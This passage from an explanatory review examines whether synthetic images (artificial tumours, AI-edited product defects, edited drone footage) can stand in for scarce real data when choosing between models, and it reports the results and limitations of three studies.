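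In the last two rows, the same process made the training and validation tumours, yet validating on synthetic scans still led to a better choice of version than validating on five real ones. Several features of the study may have limited the harm. The candidates were versions of one network, so their scores were probably inflated by similar amounts. The researchers also knew exactly where each artificial tumour was, so the labels had no model-written mistakes. And the five real scans were a weak baseline, since the version chosen with them changed considerably when the researchers used a different five.

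Later work on factory inspection found a clearer benefit. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add defects to photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. They then chose a detector for each kind by its score on the edited images. They measured regret, or how much worse the chosen detector did on real defects than the best available one. A detector's performance was the share of pairs, each with one defective and one sound image, in which it rated the defective image as more suspicious.

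Using one detector for everything gave an average regret of 0.029, even though the researchers had picked that detector with the real test data. Choosing detectors by their performance on the faintest synthetic defects reduced regret to 0.016, while using more obvious defects reduced it only to about 0.025. Nearly every detector finds an obvious defect, so such defects are little help in choosing between detectors.

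The method failed when the detectors also had to locate the defect. The detectors it chose scored 0.866 on one measure of location, compared with 0.877 for the single detector, probably because the edited areas were larger than real defects. The test was also not fully independent of the candidates, because some of them were built on DINOv3, the network the system used to find where each image had changed. The system discarded edits it couldn't detect, so the test may have left out defects that those candidates would have missed.

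*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that find debris on roads, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. An image model made the synthetic images by editing real drone footage, and people checked each one and marked the debris by hand. Every system scored lower on the synthetic images, but the systems ranked in the same order on both sets.

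In a second comparison, all four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians scored higher on synthetic images than on real ones. The best detector differed between the two sets, and three of the six pairs of detectors reversed their order. Zhi and colleagues did not test whether these reversals could be due to chance. The synthetic images included fires, water rescues and illegal fishing, while the real ones came from a general collection of drone images, so real photographs of the same situations might have changed the ranking too.
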